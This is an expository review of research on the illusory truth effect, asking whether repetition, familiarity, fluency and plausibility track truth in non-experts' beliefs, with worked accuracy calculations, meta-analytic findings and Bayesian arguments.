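# Whether Plausibility and Repetition Track Truth in Non-Experts' Beliefs About Technical Subjects

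## What it means for a belief to track the truth, and how this is tested

People hold beliefs about subjects in which they have no training, such as medicine, engineering, climate and computing. Someone who knows no chemistry and reads that lithium is the lightest metal cannot weigh the metals or follow the theory that orders them, but can notice whether the claim is familiar and whether it sounds right given what they already believe about metals. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the *illusory truth effect*, the finding that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. The finding concerns only these ratings, and although its name suggests an error, researchers disagree on whether people who rely on repetition are making a mistake.

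A cue tracks the truth when claims that have it are true more often than claims that lack it. Familiarity tracks the truth about metals, for example, if familiar claims about metals are true more often than unfamiliar ones. A cue can meet this standard and still mislead people in many individual cases. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, use a related standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, under which a mental process justifies a belief if it yields true beliefs at a high enough rate. They set that rate at anything reliably better than chance, which for a true-or-false judgment means more than half correct. A cue can meet the first standard but not the second, since in a field full of false claims the familiar ones might be true more often than the rest and still be mostly false.

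Reber and Unkelbach also use the psychologist Egon Brunswik's distinction between the fact a person wants to know and the accessible sign the person uses to judge it. Their example is the frequency of stomach cancer as a cause of death. People can't perceive this frequency directly, so they have to estimate it from a sign such as how many cases come to mind. How well the belief matches the fact then depends on how closely the belief follows the sign and how closely the sign follows the fact.

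### Plausibility, probability, familiarity and fluency

A claim's plausibility is how well it seems to a person to fit what they already believe, before they examine any evidence for it. This is close to the usage in cognitive science. *A model of plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) presents a computer model of such judgments and describes a highly plausible scenario as one that fits prior knowledge well. Plausibility in this sense depends on the person. A claim that sounds absurd to a beginner may seem obvious to a specialist, who has more knowledge for it to fit.

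Plausibility is different from probability. A storm and a faulty transformer may both be highly plausible explanations of the same power cut, whereas the probabilities of two rival explanations cannot add up to more than one. Plausibility can also change while an event's probability stays the same. *Making the Implausible Plausible* (Connell, 2004) reports two experiments in which normally implausible scenarios seemed more plausible once people were led to connect the events in them.

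Familiarity is the sense of having met a claim before. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) gives the statement that the earth is a perfect square as an example of a highly implausible claim. A person who has heard it many times will recognise it at once but may still find that it conflicts with everything else they know about the earth. The lithium claim, by contrast, can sound reasonable the first time a person hears it.

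Processing fluency is the felt ease with which a person reads or understands a statement. Repetition increases it, but so do several unrelated factors. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in either strong or moderate contrast to the background. People called the high-contrast statements true more often. Sharper print does not change how well a claim about Osorno fits what the reader knows of Chile, so the experiment varied fluency without changing plausibility as defined above. In another study, people found an aphorism more believable when it rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when it did not ("flock conjointly").

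Connell and Keane (2004) asked people to rate the plausibility of sentence pairs and varied how the second sentence followed from the first. Pairs with a causal link got the highest ratings, ahead of pairs in which one event merely came after the other, and unrelated pairs got the lowest. The researchers also varied how strongly the words in a pair are associated in ordinary text. This had no reliable effect, although closely associated words might be expected to make a pair easier to read and therefore more plausible. The ratings depended on whether the events made sense together.

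Familiarity and fluency are harder to separate, because repetition produces both. A person may remember having seen a statement and count that in its favour, or may not recognise it but find it oddly easy to read and take the ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Unkelbach cite work by Brown and Nix in which people, after a long delay, were more inclined to believe a statement if they recognised it. They also regard experiments by Begg and colleagues, and by others, as firmly establishing that repetition raises truth judgments even when people do not recognise the statement, so conscious memory of the earlier encounter cannot fully explain the effect.

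Outside the laboratory, the cues often occur together. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) points out that a coherent and valid argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, and that this ease is a legitimate reason to think better of a claim. But ease that comes from hearing the claim again does not indicate the argument's quality. People are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its source, so someone who reports that a claim "sounds right" may be reporting either kind. Researchers also use inconsistent terms. Hertwig, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1997), in *The Reiteration Effect in Hindsight Bias*, list studies that asked people for much the same judgment but called it a rating of validity, truth, probability, certainty or plausibility. An older study of "plausibility" may therefore have measured how strongly people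 believed a statement rather than how well it fitted their prior beliefs.

### What makes a subject technical

A subject is technical for a person who cannot check its claims directly, gets little feedback on whether their beliefs about it are right, and relies on what others report. Whether a subject is technical depends more on the person's position than on the subject's difficulty. For example, one statement that Hassan and Barber showed their participants was that giraffes carry their young for 425 days. The statement is easy to understand, but almost nobody outside a zoo can test it. A zookeeper with breeding records can, so the subject is not technical for the keeper.

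Feedback is perhaps the condition that people notice least. Someone who believes a forecast of dry weather and then gets rained on can trust that forecaster a little less. But a person who wrongly believes that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent) may never have an experience that conflicts with the belief. Looking the answer up helps, but it provides only another report, and the person still has to decide which report to trust.

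### The experiment of 1977

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, deliberately put people in roughly this position. They collected plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other fields that most college students were unlikely to know. Some were true, such as the one about lithium. Others were false, such as the claim about the capybara, or the claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (it was 1949). *That's just like, your opinion, man* (2023), a later study of repetition and opinions, reproduces two more of the items, the true statement that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too, and the false statement that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies.

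In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, the students rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale according to how certain they were that each was true or false. Twenty of the statements appeared in all three sessions, and the other 40 were new each time.

The average rating of the twenty repeated statements rose from 4.2 in the first session to 4.6 in the second and 4.7 in the third. Ratings of the statements that appeared only once did not change. If people had grown more generous with practice, those ratings would have risen too. The ratings of repeated statements rose whether the statements were true or false. Hasher and colleagues concluded that people apparently use how often they encounter a plausible statement as a criterion for its truth.

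The choice of statements made the effect more likely to appear. An average of 4.2 is close to the middle of a seven-point scale, where people have no strong opinion and a rating can easily move. The experiment alone therefore provides little evidence about statements that people know to be true or false, or find absurd.

Most later experiments follow a simplified version of this design, described in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021). In an *exposure phase*, people read or hear a set of statements, and may also rate them for something like familiarity or interest. Minutes to months later, in a *test phase*, they judge the truth of a set of statements, usually half repeated and half new. In the 1977 study, each session both tested the students and exposed them to statements that would be repeated later. *Systematic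 review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies and found an effect that is small by the usual conventions.

Researchers measure the effect in two ways. They can compare a statement's rating at test with its rating at exposure. This holds the statement constant, but people may have begun to use the scale differently. Or they can compare old statements with new ones at test. The old statements might happen to be more believable to begin with, so experimenters rotate which statements are old and which are new. Hassan and Barber, for instance, divided 100 statements into ten sets and made ten versions of their experiment, so that across all participants every set served equally often as old and as new.

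### Why a rise in belief is not a rise in accuracy

If people rate repeated statements as truer, a researcher still has to look at true and false statements separately to find out whether repetition makes people better or worse judges of truth. The researcher also has to distinguish *discrimination*, the ability to rate true claims higher than false ones, from *response bias*, a general readiness to say "true" whatever the claim.

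Suppose people judge 100 true and 100 false statements. When the statements are new, people call 55 of the true ones and 45 of the false ones "true", so they know only a little. They are right about 55 true statements and 55 false ones, or 110 out of 200 (55%). After repetition, they call 65 of the true statements and 55 of the false ones "true". They are now right about ten more true statements but ten fewer false ones, so their total is still 110.

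| | True statements called "true" | False statements called "true" | All statements called "true" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statements | 55% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| After repetition | 65% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| If repetition had helped only true statements | 65% | 45% | 55% | 60% |

The arithmetic is general. If *h* is the share of true statements that people call "true" and *f* is the share of false statements that they call "true", then with equal numbers of each

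accuracy = ½*h* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*h* − *f*).

Only the gap between *h* and *f* counts, and in the example it is ten points both before and after repetition. Psychologists often prefer a measure called *d′*, which converts each share into a position on the normal curve before taking the difference. It is practically the same for the new statements (0.25) and the repeated ones (0.26). Repetition has therefore raised belief without improving discrimination between true and false statements. Equal numbers of true and false statements are essential to this result, because in a set with more true statements the same shift would raise accuracy.

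The 1977 result fits the second row because the students' ratings of repeated statements rose whether the statements were true or false. Their ratings of new statements did not rise. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (2023) reports the same pattern among people who could tell true from false fairly well. Participants rated true items as more accurate than false ones and repeated items as more accurate than new ones, but the coefficient for truth was about ten times the coefficient for repetition (33 against 3.12). The test for whether repetition affected true and false items differently was not significant. That does not prove the two increases were equal, and in separate analyses the estimated increase was somewhat larger for false items (4.39 against 3.16).

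Some experiments cannot test whether people become better at telling true statements from false ones. Hassan and Barber used only true statements, partly to avoid leaving anyone with a false belief. Their results therefore measure only how much belief rises.

Even experiments that include both true and false statements have a further limit. The experimenter chooses which statements to repeat, normally without regard to their truth, so repetition carries no information about truth in the laboratory. Outside it, editors, teachers, advertisers and neighbours decide what people hear again, and their choices may favour true claims or false ones. A standard experiment can measure how strongly belief follows repetition, which is the first of Brunswik's links, but evidence on the second, whether repetition goes with truth, has to come from the claims people actually meet. The same holds for plausibility,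 which depends on prior beliefs that may be sound in one field and badly wrong in another. A full test of either cue must therefore establish whether it goes with truth in the world and whether people use it only where it does.

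## The view that repetition raises belief in true and false claims alike

According to one view of the illusory truth effect, repetition makes people more confident in a claim without making them better at judging whether it is true. A person with no medical training who heard a true claim and a false claim about vaccines twice each would believe both more. Many experiments support this view, and the leading explanations of the effect do not directly depend on whether the claim is true.

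The largest summary of that record is the 2026 meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues in *Nature Communications*, which combines 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The researchers measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated the overall effect at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. In the experiments of Hassan and Barber, people's average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of about two-thirds of a point on a six-point scale, so an effect of 0.37 would be about a quarter of a point. Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed people a statement several times before the test, so their estimate is for one earlier encounter.

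An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), which Ye and colleagues summarise, covered 51 studies from before 2007. The average effect was 0.39 when researchers compared a statement's rating at test with its own earlier rating, and 0.53 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. Ye and colleagues used only the second kind of comparison. Their figure is lower mostly because of the correction, so it does not mean that the effect has shrunk since 2006.

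### Publication bias and the correction for it

Without the correction, the 2026 estimate would have been 0.57. That figure appears in the *Peer Review File*, the reviewers' reports and authors' replies that the journal released with the paper. The first draft had no correction, and a statistical reviewer asked for one, arguing that the reported effects were probably inflated.

According to Ye and colleagues, the systematic map by Henderson and colleagues found that 96% of studies of repetition's effect on belief reported a statistically significant result. Small studies of a modest effect should miss it fairly often by chance, so the near absence of null results suggests that some went unpublished. Ye and colleagues then plotted each effect against the precision of its study. In an unbiased literature, the imprecise studies scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Here most of them fell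 on the positive side, in the region of statistical significance, and few fell just short of it.

The correction, known as PEESE, fits a line through the studies:

effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (standard error)²

The standard error shrinks as studies get larger, so the intercept *b*₀ is the effect the line predicts for a study so large that it has no sampling error. If small studies are published mainly when they find large effects, the line slopes upward and *b*₀ is lower than the simple average, as it was here.

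This procedure cannot show that unpublished studies exist, because small studies may find larger effects for other reasons, such as closer supervision of participants. Ye and colleagues also warn that PEESE becomes less accurate when effects vary greatly between studies. Their calculation required the correlation between a person's ratings of repeated and new statements, which no article reported, so they had to fill in the missing values. Other ways of filling them in gave effect estimates between 0.35 and 0.44. All of these are clearly above zero, so there is little doubt that the effect exists, though its size is uncertain.

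The effects varied greatly. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45 around the average of 0.37. Part of this spread comes from experiments that labelled some statements as false when participants first encountered them, which on average reversed the effect. Differences in materials and procedure explained about 37% of the variation between studies. The gain for any particular repeated claim may therefore be quite different from 0.37.

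### Gains for true and false statements

Repetition raised ratings of true statements by 0.46 and ratings of false ones by 0.33, but the difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. Repetition raised ratings of statements that are neither true nor false, such as opinions and meaningless sentences, by 0.31. The share of true statements in an experiment's materials did not detectably change the size of the effect.

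Any advantage that repetition gives true statements over false ones is small and does not appear reliably, though the evidence does not establish that the gains are exactly equal. Taken at face value, gains of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones would mean that repetition helps people a little, but the two figures come from partly different studies. About half of the effect sizes could not be included in the comparison because the original researchers had mixed true and false statements or had not said which were which. The 2023 study of misinformation sharing compared true and false items within the same experiment and found a slightly larger gain for the false ones.

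The choice of statements also makes similar gains in belief likely for true and false claims. Researchers usually pick statements whose truth participants do not know, or "neutral" statements, which people are equally likely to accept in a true or a false version. Participants who know nothing that favours the true version have no basis for raising their belief in it more than in the false one. The result therefore applies best to claims that people cannot judge for themselves, which include much of what non-experts hear about a technical field.

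### Fluency and the referential theory

Processing fluency is central to most explanations of the effect. Reading a statement leaves a trace in memory that makes a second reading easier. Readers have often found easily processed statements to be true, so they take the ease as a sign of truth, whatever caused it.

Studies that change fluency without repeating anything support this account. Hassan and Barber cite work by Lev-Ari and Keysar in which people rated statements as truer when the speaker was easier to understand, much as they do with clearer print. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Unkelbach (2007) in which participants learned to associate ease with falsehood and then rated easier statements as less true. Ease thus seems to be a cue whose meaning people learn, which would be hard to explain if repetition strengthened belief directly.

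Unkelbach and Rom (2017) proposed a different starting point, the *referential theory*. The words of a statement call up things already in a person's memory, which may or may not be linked. "Student" and "teacher" are strongly linked for most people, while "sailor" and "secretary" are not. Each time a person encounters a statement, its elements become active together and the links between them grow stronger. The person then judges the statement by how coherently its elements are linked.

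Related knowledge, like repetition, can make a claim more believable whether or not it is true. *The illusory certainty*, a study of people's confidence in their truth judgments, gives the example of the claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey. Someone may know that California has large birds of prey and that condors are large, and these facts support each other. The same claim about the California sparrow hawk has no such support. Both claims are false because the Andean condor is larger, but the related facts that make the first claim seem coherent don't show this.

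The fluency account and the referential theory overlap because a statement whose elements already have strong links is also easier to process. Hassan and Barber treat fluency as a result of coherence in memory, and on that reading the referential theory explains why processing is easier. Both accounts predict that people will read repeated statements faster, so measuring reading speed cannot separate them. To do that, a researcher has to vary either the ease of processing or the strength of the links while holding the other constant.

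Clearer print makes a statement easier to process, and the referential theory by itself does not explain why that should raise belief. Changes in print have smaller effects than repetition does, but one reviewer in the *Peer Review File* objected that this comparison means little unless the researcher has first made sure that the two manipulations feel equally easy. Without that check, the smaller effects do not show that links in memory matter more than ease. According to Udry and Barber (2023), as Ye and colleagues describe their account, repeating the same elements does not produce the effect if the second statement connects them in a way that conflicts with the first. Familiarity with the words alone would predict a rise in belief even then. Paraphrases do produce the effect. Ye and colleagues found 16 effect sizes for statements repeated in new wording, and these averaged 0.63, against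 0.36 for exact repetitions, a difference that was not significant. Both theories can explain the effect of paraphrases, because a familiar idea may be easy to grasp in unfamiliar words.

Other evidence is hard to explain by fluency alone. *Illusory implications* reports three experiments in which people read a premise, such as the false claim that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. They later rated a statement they had not seen, such as that the race took place during both world wars. Their ratings rose or fell depending on what the premise implied, whereas ease or familiarity should only have raised them. The paper favours an explanation associated with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that people believe what they are told by default. The referential theory might also explain the result if links in memory can count against a statement as well as for it. However,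 these experiments tested implications of what people had read, so they may reveal a second process that operates alongside the ordinary repetition effect.

Ye and colleagues say they cannot use their results to choose between the theories, because the features they could code across studies do not match the points on which the theories disagree. The choice matters less for the question of truth, because people draw on their own memory whether they rely on ease, coherence or default belief. A true claim gains an advantage only if something already in memory favours it.

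### What further repetitions add

Hassan and Barber tested how far belief keeps rising as a statement is repeated. Participants first rated how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, which appeared up to nine times each in the first experiment and up to 27 times in the second. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Earlier presentations | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
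|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, first experiment (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Mean rating, second experiment (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first presentation produced about half of the total increase in each experiment. In the second, ratings did not rise significantly after nine presentations. Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic:

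rating = *a* + *b* × log(1 + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of earlier presentations. On this curve, belief rises by the same amount each time 1 + *n* doubles, so the first presentation raises belief as much as the tenth through nineteenth combined. The curve matched people's ratings better than a straight line did in both experiments, with average correlations of 0.52 against 0.46 in the first and 0.56 against 0.47 in the second.

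However, a straight line is a weak alternative to compare with the logarithmic curve. A logarithmic curve drawn through the first and last points of the second experiment predicts a rating of 3.90 after one presentation, well below the observed 4.26. Ratings rose faster at the start than this curve does, and levelled off sooner. A curve with a ceiling might fit them at least as well, and it would imply that belief in a slogan heard hundreds of times approaches a limit, whereas a logarithmic curve keeps rising. The samples were also small. About two-thirds of the people who agreed to take part dropped out or failed attention checks, and those who remained had spent about an hour reading trivia.

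Earlier studies also found that repetition has a diminishing effect on belief. Arkes and colleagues had people judge statements in six sessions and found a significant rise in belief only between the first two. DiFonzo and colleagues repeated rumours up to nine times and found ever smaller gains. Koch and Zerback had people read a newspaper interview that stated up to seven times that microcredits reduce poverty. Repetition increased belief in the claim, but it also led readers to suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which worked against belief.

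Because the curve flattens after the first few encounters, people who judge claims by familiarity will barely favor the one they have heard more often. Hassan and Barber used only true statements, but if false ones follow the same curve, a false claim heard nine times will seem nearly as true as a true claim heard 27 times (4.78 against 4.87).

### How long the effect lasts

The effect of repetition on belief lasted at least a month in a study by Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), long enough to matter outside the laboratory. *The Trajectory of Truth* was a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan of a study before the researchers collect data. The 567 people analysed judged statements immediately after the first encounter and again after a day, a week and a month, with different repeated statements each time. They rated repeated statements as truer than new ones at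 all four intervals, with overall averages of 4.52 and 4.14.

The average effect in the 2026 meta-analysis was 0.46 when people were tested immediately and 0.25 when they were tested more than a week later. These figures suggest a decline, but the studies behind them differ in many other ways. When Ye and colleagues adjusted for those differences, tests later on the same day showed a smaller effect than tests within the week, and the difference between tests later on the same day and tests after more than a week was not significant. The effect evidently outlasts the session in which people first meet a claim, but it is less clear how quickly it weakens.

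### News, social media and everyday settings

Interest in repetition began outside the laboratory. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a survey by Allport and Lepkin, conducted long before the internet, which found that people were more likely to believe rumours they had heard before. A survey of this kind can't show whether hearing a rumour made people believe it. Those who believed it may have remembered it better, or had friends who passed such rumours on.

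Experiments with news avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees which headline. Hassan and Barber cite work by Pennycook and colleagues that used actual fake-news headlines from the 2016 American election. Earlier exposure raised belief even in headlines that clashed with a person's politics. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result for climate science, on which people already had a view.

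Ye and colleagues found a smaller average effect for headlines formatted as social media posts (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41). The interval for headlines, 0.01 to 0.34, barely excludes zero. They suggest that researchers who study headlines often choose them without checking that people are undecided about them. Readers can also tell real news from false news fairly well, and the look of a social media post may make them wary. If the first explanation is right, the lower figure reflects what people know about the news and should not apply to headlines about subjects they know nothing about.

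Where people are tested seems to make little difference. The effect averaged 0.40 in online studies and 0.31 in face-to-face studies, which is not a significant difference. But people who rate statements at home are still taking part in an experiment. Studies of repetition in ordinary life are much rarer, although *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) cites one field demonstration by Fazio and colleagues.

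Hassan and Barber also point to a study of American television viewers in early 2020. On Fox News, Tucker Carlson warned of COVID-19 from early February, while Sean Hannity compared it to flu until mid-March. Greater viewership of Hannity relative to Carlson was associated with about a third more cases and deaths on the dates the researchers examined. Hassan and Barber presume that viewers believed messages they had heard repeatedly. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition, because both presenters repeated their messages. It mainly shows what may happen when audiences hear different claims, and a single broadcast from a trusted presenter might have had some of the same effect.

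### Differences between people

Zajdler and Schnuerch cite earlier analyses by De Keersmaecker and colleagues and by Schnuerch and Rouder, in which people showed either a positive effect of repetition or none, and nobody showed a truly negative one. These analyses suggest that the average effect does not conceal people who grow suspicious of a claim when they hear it again.

Zajdler and Schnuerch themselves reanalysed 32 sets of data to find out how well experiments can measure one person's susceptibility. They calculated a ratio, γ, which compares how much people truly differ in the effect with how much a single person's ratings fluctuate from statement to statement. The reliability of the measurement then depends on γ and on *L*, the number of repeated statements (and of new ones) that each person rates:

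reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/*L*)

Reliability here means the correlation expected if the same people took the same experiment twice. The median γ was 0.41, which gives a reliability of 0.75 with 36 repeated and 36 new statements. In the Stroop task, a standard test of attention in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour, γ is typically about 0.10, so the same reliability would take 600 trials of each kind. Experiments on repetition therefore measure differences between people comparatively well, although the median reliability across the data sets was only 0.62 and γ ranged from 0.03 to 0.81.

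These figures support the idea that some people are consistently more swayed by repetition than others. But they come mostly from single measurement occasions, so they do not establish that a person who is highly susceptible today will still be so next year. Researchers have also had little success identifying who is susceptible. Stump and colleagues found a link with the need for cognitive closure, a desire for firm answers, in one study, but De Keersmaecker and colleagues found none in several large samples. Zajdler and Schnuerch think that unreliable measurement may explain some of these conflicts, since it makes real correlations look weaker than they are.

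### Experiments in which repetition carries no information

All of these results describe how people respond to repetition. They do not establish whether this response leaves people with more false beliefs, because researchers normally repeat true and false statements equally often, while outside the laboratory one kind may be repeated more than the other.

In this example, a researcher shows people 40 true and 40 false statements and repeats 40 of the 80. As in the earlier example, people call 55% of new true statements and 45% of new false ones "true", and repetition adds ten percentage points to both. Only the researcher's choice of statements to repeat changes between rows of the following table, while people's response to repetition stays the same.

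| True statements repeated | False statements repeated | Correct answers out of 80 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 44 | 55% |
| 30 | 10 | 46 | 57.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 42 | 52.5% |

Without any effect of repetition, accuracy would be 55% in all three cases. In this example, the tendency to believe repeated statements therefore raises accuracy modestly when true statements are repeated more often and lowers it modestly when false ones are. Almost all the experiments supporting the view resemble the first row.

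The meta-analysis does not fill this gap. Ye and colleagues found that the size of the effect did not depend on the share of true statements in the materials. But a researcher can use materials that are 80% true and still repeat true and false statements at the same rate, in which case a repeated statement is no more likely to be true than a new one. Unkelbach's reversal experiment suggests that people might respond differently if repeated statements were more likely to be true, since his participants changed how they used ease once they had learned that it was associated with falsehood.

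## The view that repetition is a reasonable sign of truth

If people outside the laboratory repeat true claims more often than false ones, then having heard a claim before is a useful sign that it is true. Reber and Unkelbach defend a version of this view with an argument from probability theory. Other researchers have tested the related prediction that people rely less on repetition where it is a poor sign of truth.

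### The argument from Bayes' theorem

Reber and Unkelbach conclude that people are justified in using processing fluency as a sign of truth if most of the statements they encounter are true. They start from Goldman's reliabilist standard for justified belief and require only that a process give the right answer more than half the time. They then consider only statements that a person has encountered before, which are fluent for that reason, and ask what share of them is true.

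Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Here P(true | fluent) is the probability that a statement is true given that it is easy to process, and P(true) is the base rate, the share of statements the person has encountered that are true. The next premise is that encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false, if the person doesn't know which it is. P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) are then equal and cancel out, so P(true | fluent) = P(true). If 90% of the statements a person has encountered are true, then 90% of the fluent ones are true as well.

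The premise of equal fluency is a simplification. Reber and Unkelbach point out that false statements may be harder to process because they fit less well with what a person already knows. Fluency would then favour true statements, which would strengthen their argument. But if a false claim fitted a beginner's picture of a subject better than the true one did, their argument would be weaker, because fluency would favour the false claim.

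To estimate how accurate people would be, Reber and Unkelbach also need to know how often people believe fluent statements. They take this from Unkelbach and Stahl's experiment in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, in which 71 students judged 120 difficult statements. The students had seen half of the statements about 30 minutes earlier and called 58.7% of those "true". Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60% and apply it to 100 fluent statements, of which they assume 90 are true.

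| | True statements | False statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged "true" | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Judged "false" | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The correct answers are the 54 true statements judged "true" and the 4 false ones judged "false", so accuracy is 58%. If *p* is the share of fluent statements that are true and *j* is the share that people call "true", then

accuracy = *pj* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *j*) = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*j* − ½).

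Accuracy is above one half whenever *p* and *j* are both above one half. If most fluent statements were false, the same tendency to judge them true would make people less accurate than if they guessed.

However, 58% is a poor score here, since someone who answered "true" every time would be right about 90 of the 100 statements. Reber and Unkelbach note that people often match probabilities, which means that if an answer is right 75% of the time, they choose it 75% of the time instead of always. But a person who matched probabilities in this example would say "true" 90% of the time and be right 82% of the time. People who say "true" only 60% of the time lose most of the advantage they could get from the statements being mainly true.

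The 58% comes from a general readiness to say "true" where most statements are true, not from any ability to tell true statements from false ones, since people call 60% of each kind "true". A person who was equally ready to believe statements they had never heard would do just as well without using repetition. The 60% also does not establish that the students were using fluency. Reber and Unkelbach compare it with 50%, but someone who calls 60% of all statements "true", old and new alike, would also exceed 50%. A test of whether the students used fluency should compare old statements with new ones.

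### Whether repeated claims are truer than new ones

The argument covers only statements a person has already encountered, so it cannot show that repeated claims are true more often than new ones.

| Familiar claims that are true | New claims that are true | All claims that are true | Effect of learning that a claim is familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 65% | Chance of truth rises from 65% to 80% |
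| 80% | 80% | 80% | None |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | Chance of truth falls from 70% to 60% |

In the first row, 80 of the 130 true claims are familiar (62%), but only 20 of the 70 false ones are (29%). Familiarity is about twice as common among true claims as among false ones, so it is evidence of truth. In the second row, half of the true claims and half of the false ones are familiar. Four in five familiar claims are true, so a person is right to believe them, but has no reason to believe them more than new ones. The illusory truth effect is greater belief in repeated statements than in new ones, so it is a mistake here. In the third row, familiarity is evidence against a claim, even though most familiar claims are still true.

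Reber and Unkelbach accept that a justified belief in familiar statements does not justify disbelief in new ones. They also report that a reviewer of their paper did a calculation covering all possible statements. The reviewer supposed that one statement in 1,000 is true, and that a person finds a third of the true statements fluent but only one in 1,000 of the false ones. Fluency then raises the chance that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%, but still fails the test of being right more than half the time. In the example with 90 true statements, fluency passes that test without raising the chance of truth.

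For everyday purposes, repetition is a sign of truth only if claims that people have heard before are more likely to be true than claims they are hearing for the first time. The set of all possible statements is a poor comparison because nobody ever utters most of the false ones, whereas somebody has chosen to make any claim that people hear, even for the first time.

Researchers have shown that familiarity can indicate a city's size. Reber and Unkelbach describe work by Goldstein and Gigerenzer in which students said whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. German students, who often knew only San Diego, did better than American students, who knew both. Foreign newspapers write more about large cities, so people are more likely to recognise them. The researchers could check this link because they could measure population, newspaper coverage and recognition separately. Hardly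 any such measurements exist for the truth of the statements people hear.

### Why true claims might be repeated more often

Reber and Unkelbach have no direct measurements of how many familiar statements are true, but they offer several reasons to expect that most are. One draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people in cooperative conversation try to say only what they believe. Listeners may therefore expect most of what they hear to be true. As preliminary evidence, Reber and Unkelbach cite a study of cancer information that found inaccuracies in under 2% of cases, both on Wikipedia and in a peer-reviewed database of the US National Cancer Institute.

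Reference works are a favourable sample because their editors' job is to remove errors. In a technical subject, a sincere speaker can easily be wrong. Sincerity also makes claims more likely to be true whether people hear them once or twice. It is a reason to trust people in general, so it is consistent with the case in which 80% of familiar claims and 80% of new ones are true.

A better reason for trusting repeated claims in particular is that a factual question has one true answer and many false ones. Reber and Unkelbach use the example of the height of the pyramid of Cheops, which they give as 138.75 metres. Any other number would be false. Suppose ten guidebooks print the height, seven correctly and three each with a different wrong figure. A reader who opens one book has a 70% chance of finding the right figure, but a figure that appears in two of them must be right.

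Repetition is a weaker sign of truth if the mistakes are the same. If seven of ten books give the right height and the other three share one wrong figure, 21 pairs of books agree on the right height and 3 pairs on the wrong one. A figure found in two books is then right 87.5% of the time, compared with 70% for a single book. But if six of the ten books share the error, a repeated figure is right in only 6 of 21 pairs (29%), compared with 40% for a single book. Agreement favours whichever version is more common, so repetition helps when that version is true and misleads when it is false. The calculations also depend on the books being independent, which they are not if some copied from others.

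Reber and Unkelbach also appeal to coherence. True statements about the planets must be consistent with one another, so an inconsistent set contains at least one falsehood. Experiments by Topolinski and colleagues found that people process groups of three related words more easily than groups of three unrelated words, which suggests that difficulty in processing can signal a lack of coherence. But false statements can also be consistent with one another. The argument also concerns how well a statement fits with others, so it does little to show that hearing the same statement again is a sign of truth.

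In some settings, people also repeat claims for reasons unrelated to truth. Reber and Unkelbach name advertising and political campaigns, and add that authoritarian governments suppress true information to keep it unfamiliar. Under such a government, an unfamiliar claim might well be more likely to be true than a familiar one. Even accurate news can mislead people about how common things are, because editors choose stories for how interesting they are. Americans saw many more reports of homicide than of stomach cancer when stomach cancer caused about five times as many deaths.

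### Learning to treat ease as a sign of falsehood

If people believe fluent statements because fluency has usually gone with truth, they should stop when that relationship changes. Unkelbach (2007) tested this in three experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. In a training phase, participants first saw statements they already knew to be true or false, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. The colour contrast between text and background made some statements easier to read than others. For some participants, all the easy statements were true and all the hard ones false, and for others it was the reverse.

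Everyone then judged statements whose truth they did not know, such as one about how cactuses reproduce. People who had learned that easy statements were true rated easy statements as truer, as usual. Those who had learned the opposite rated the hard ones as truer. In the last experiment, the training again used colour contrast, but the test used repetition, and people with the reversed training believed repeated statements less than new ones. They had apparently learned to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, whether it came from clear print or from having seen the statement before.

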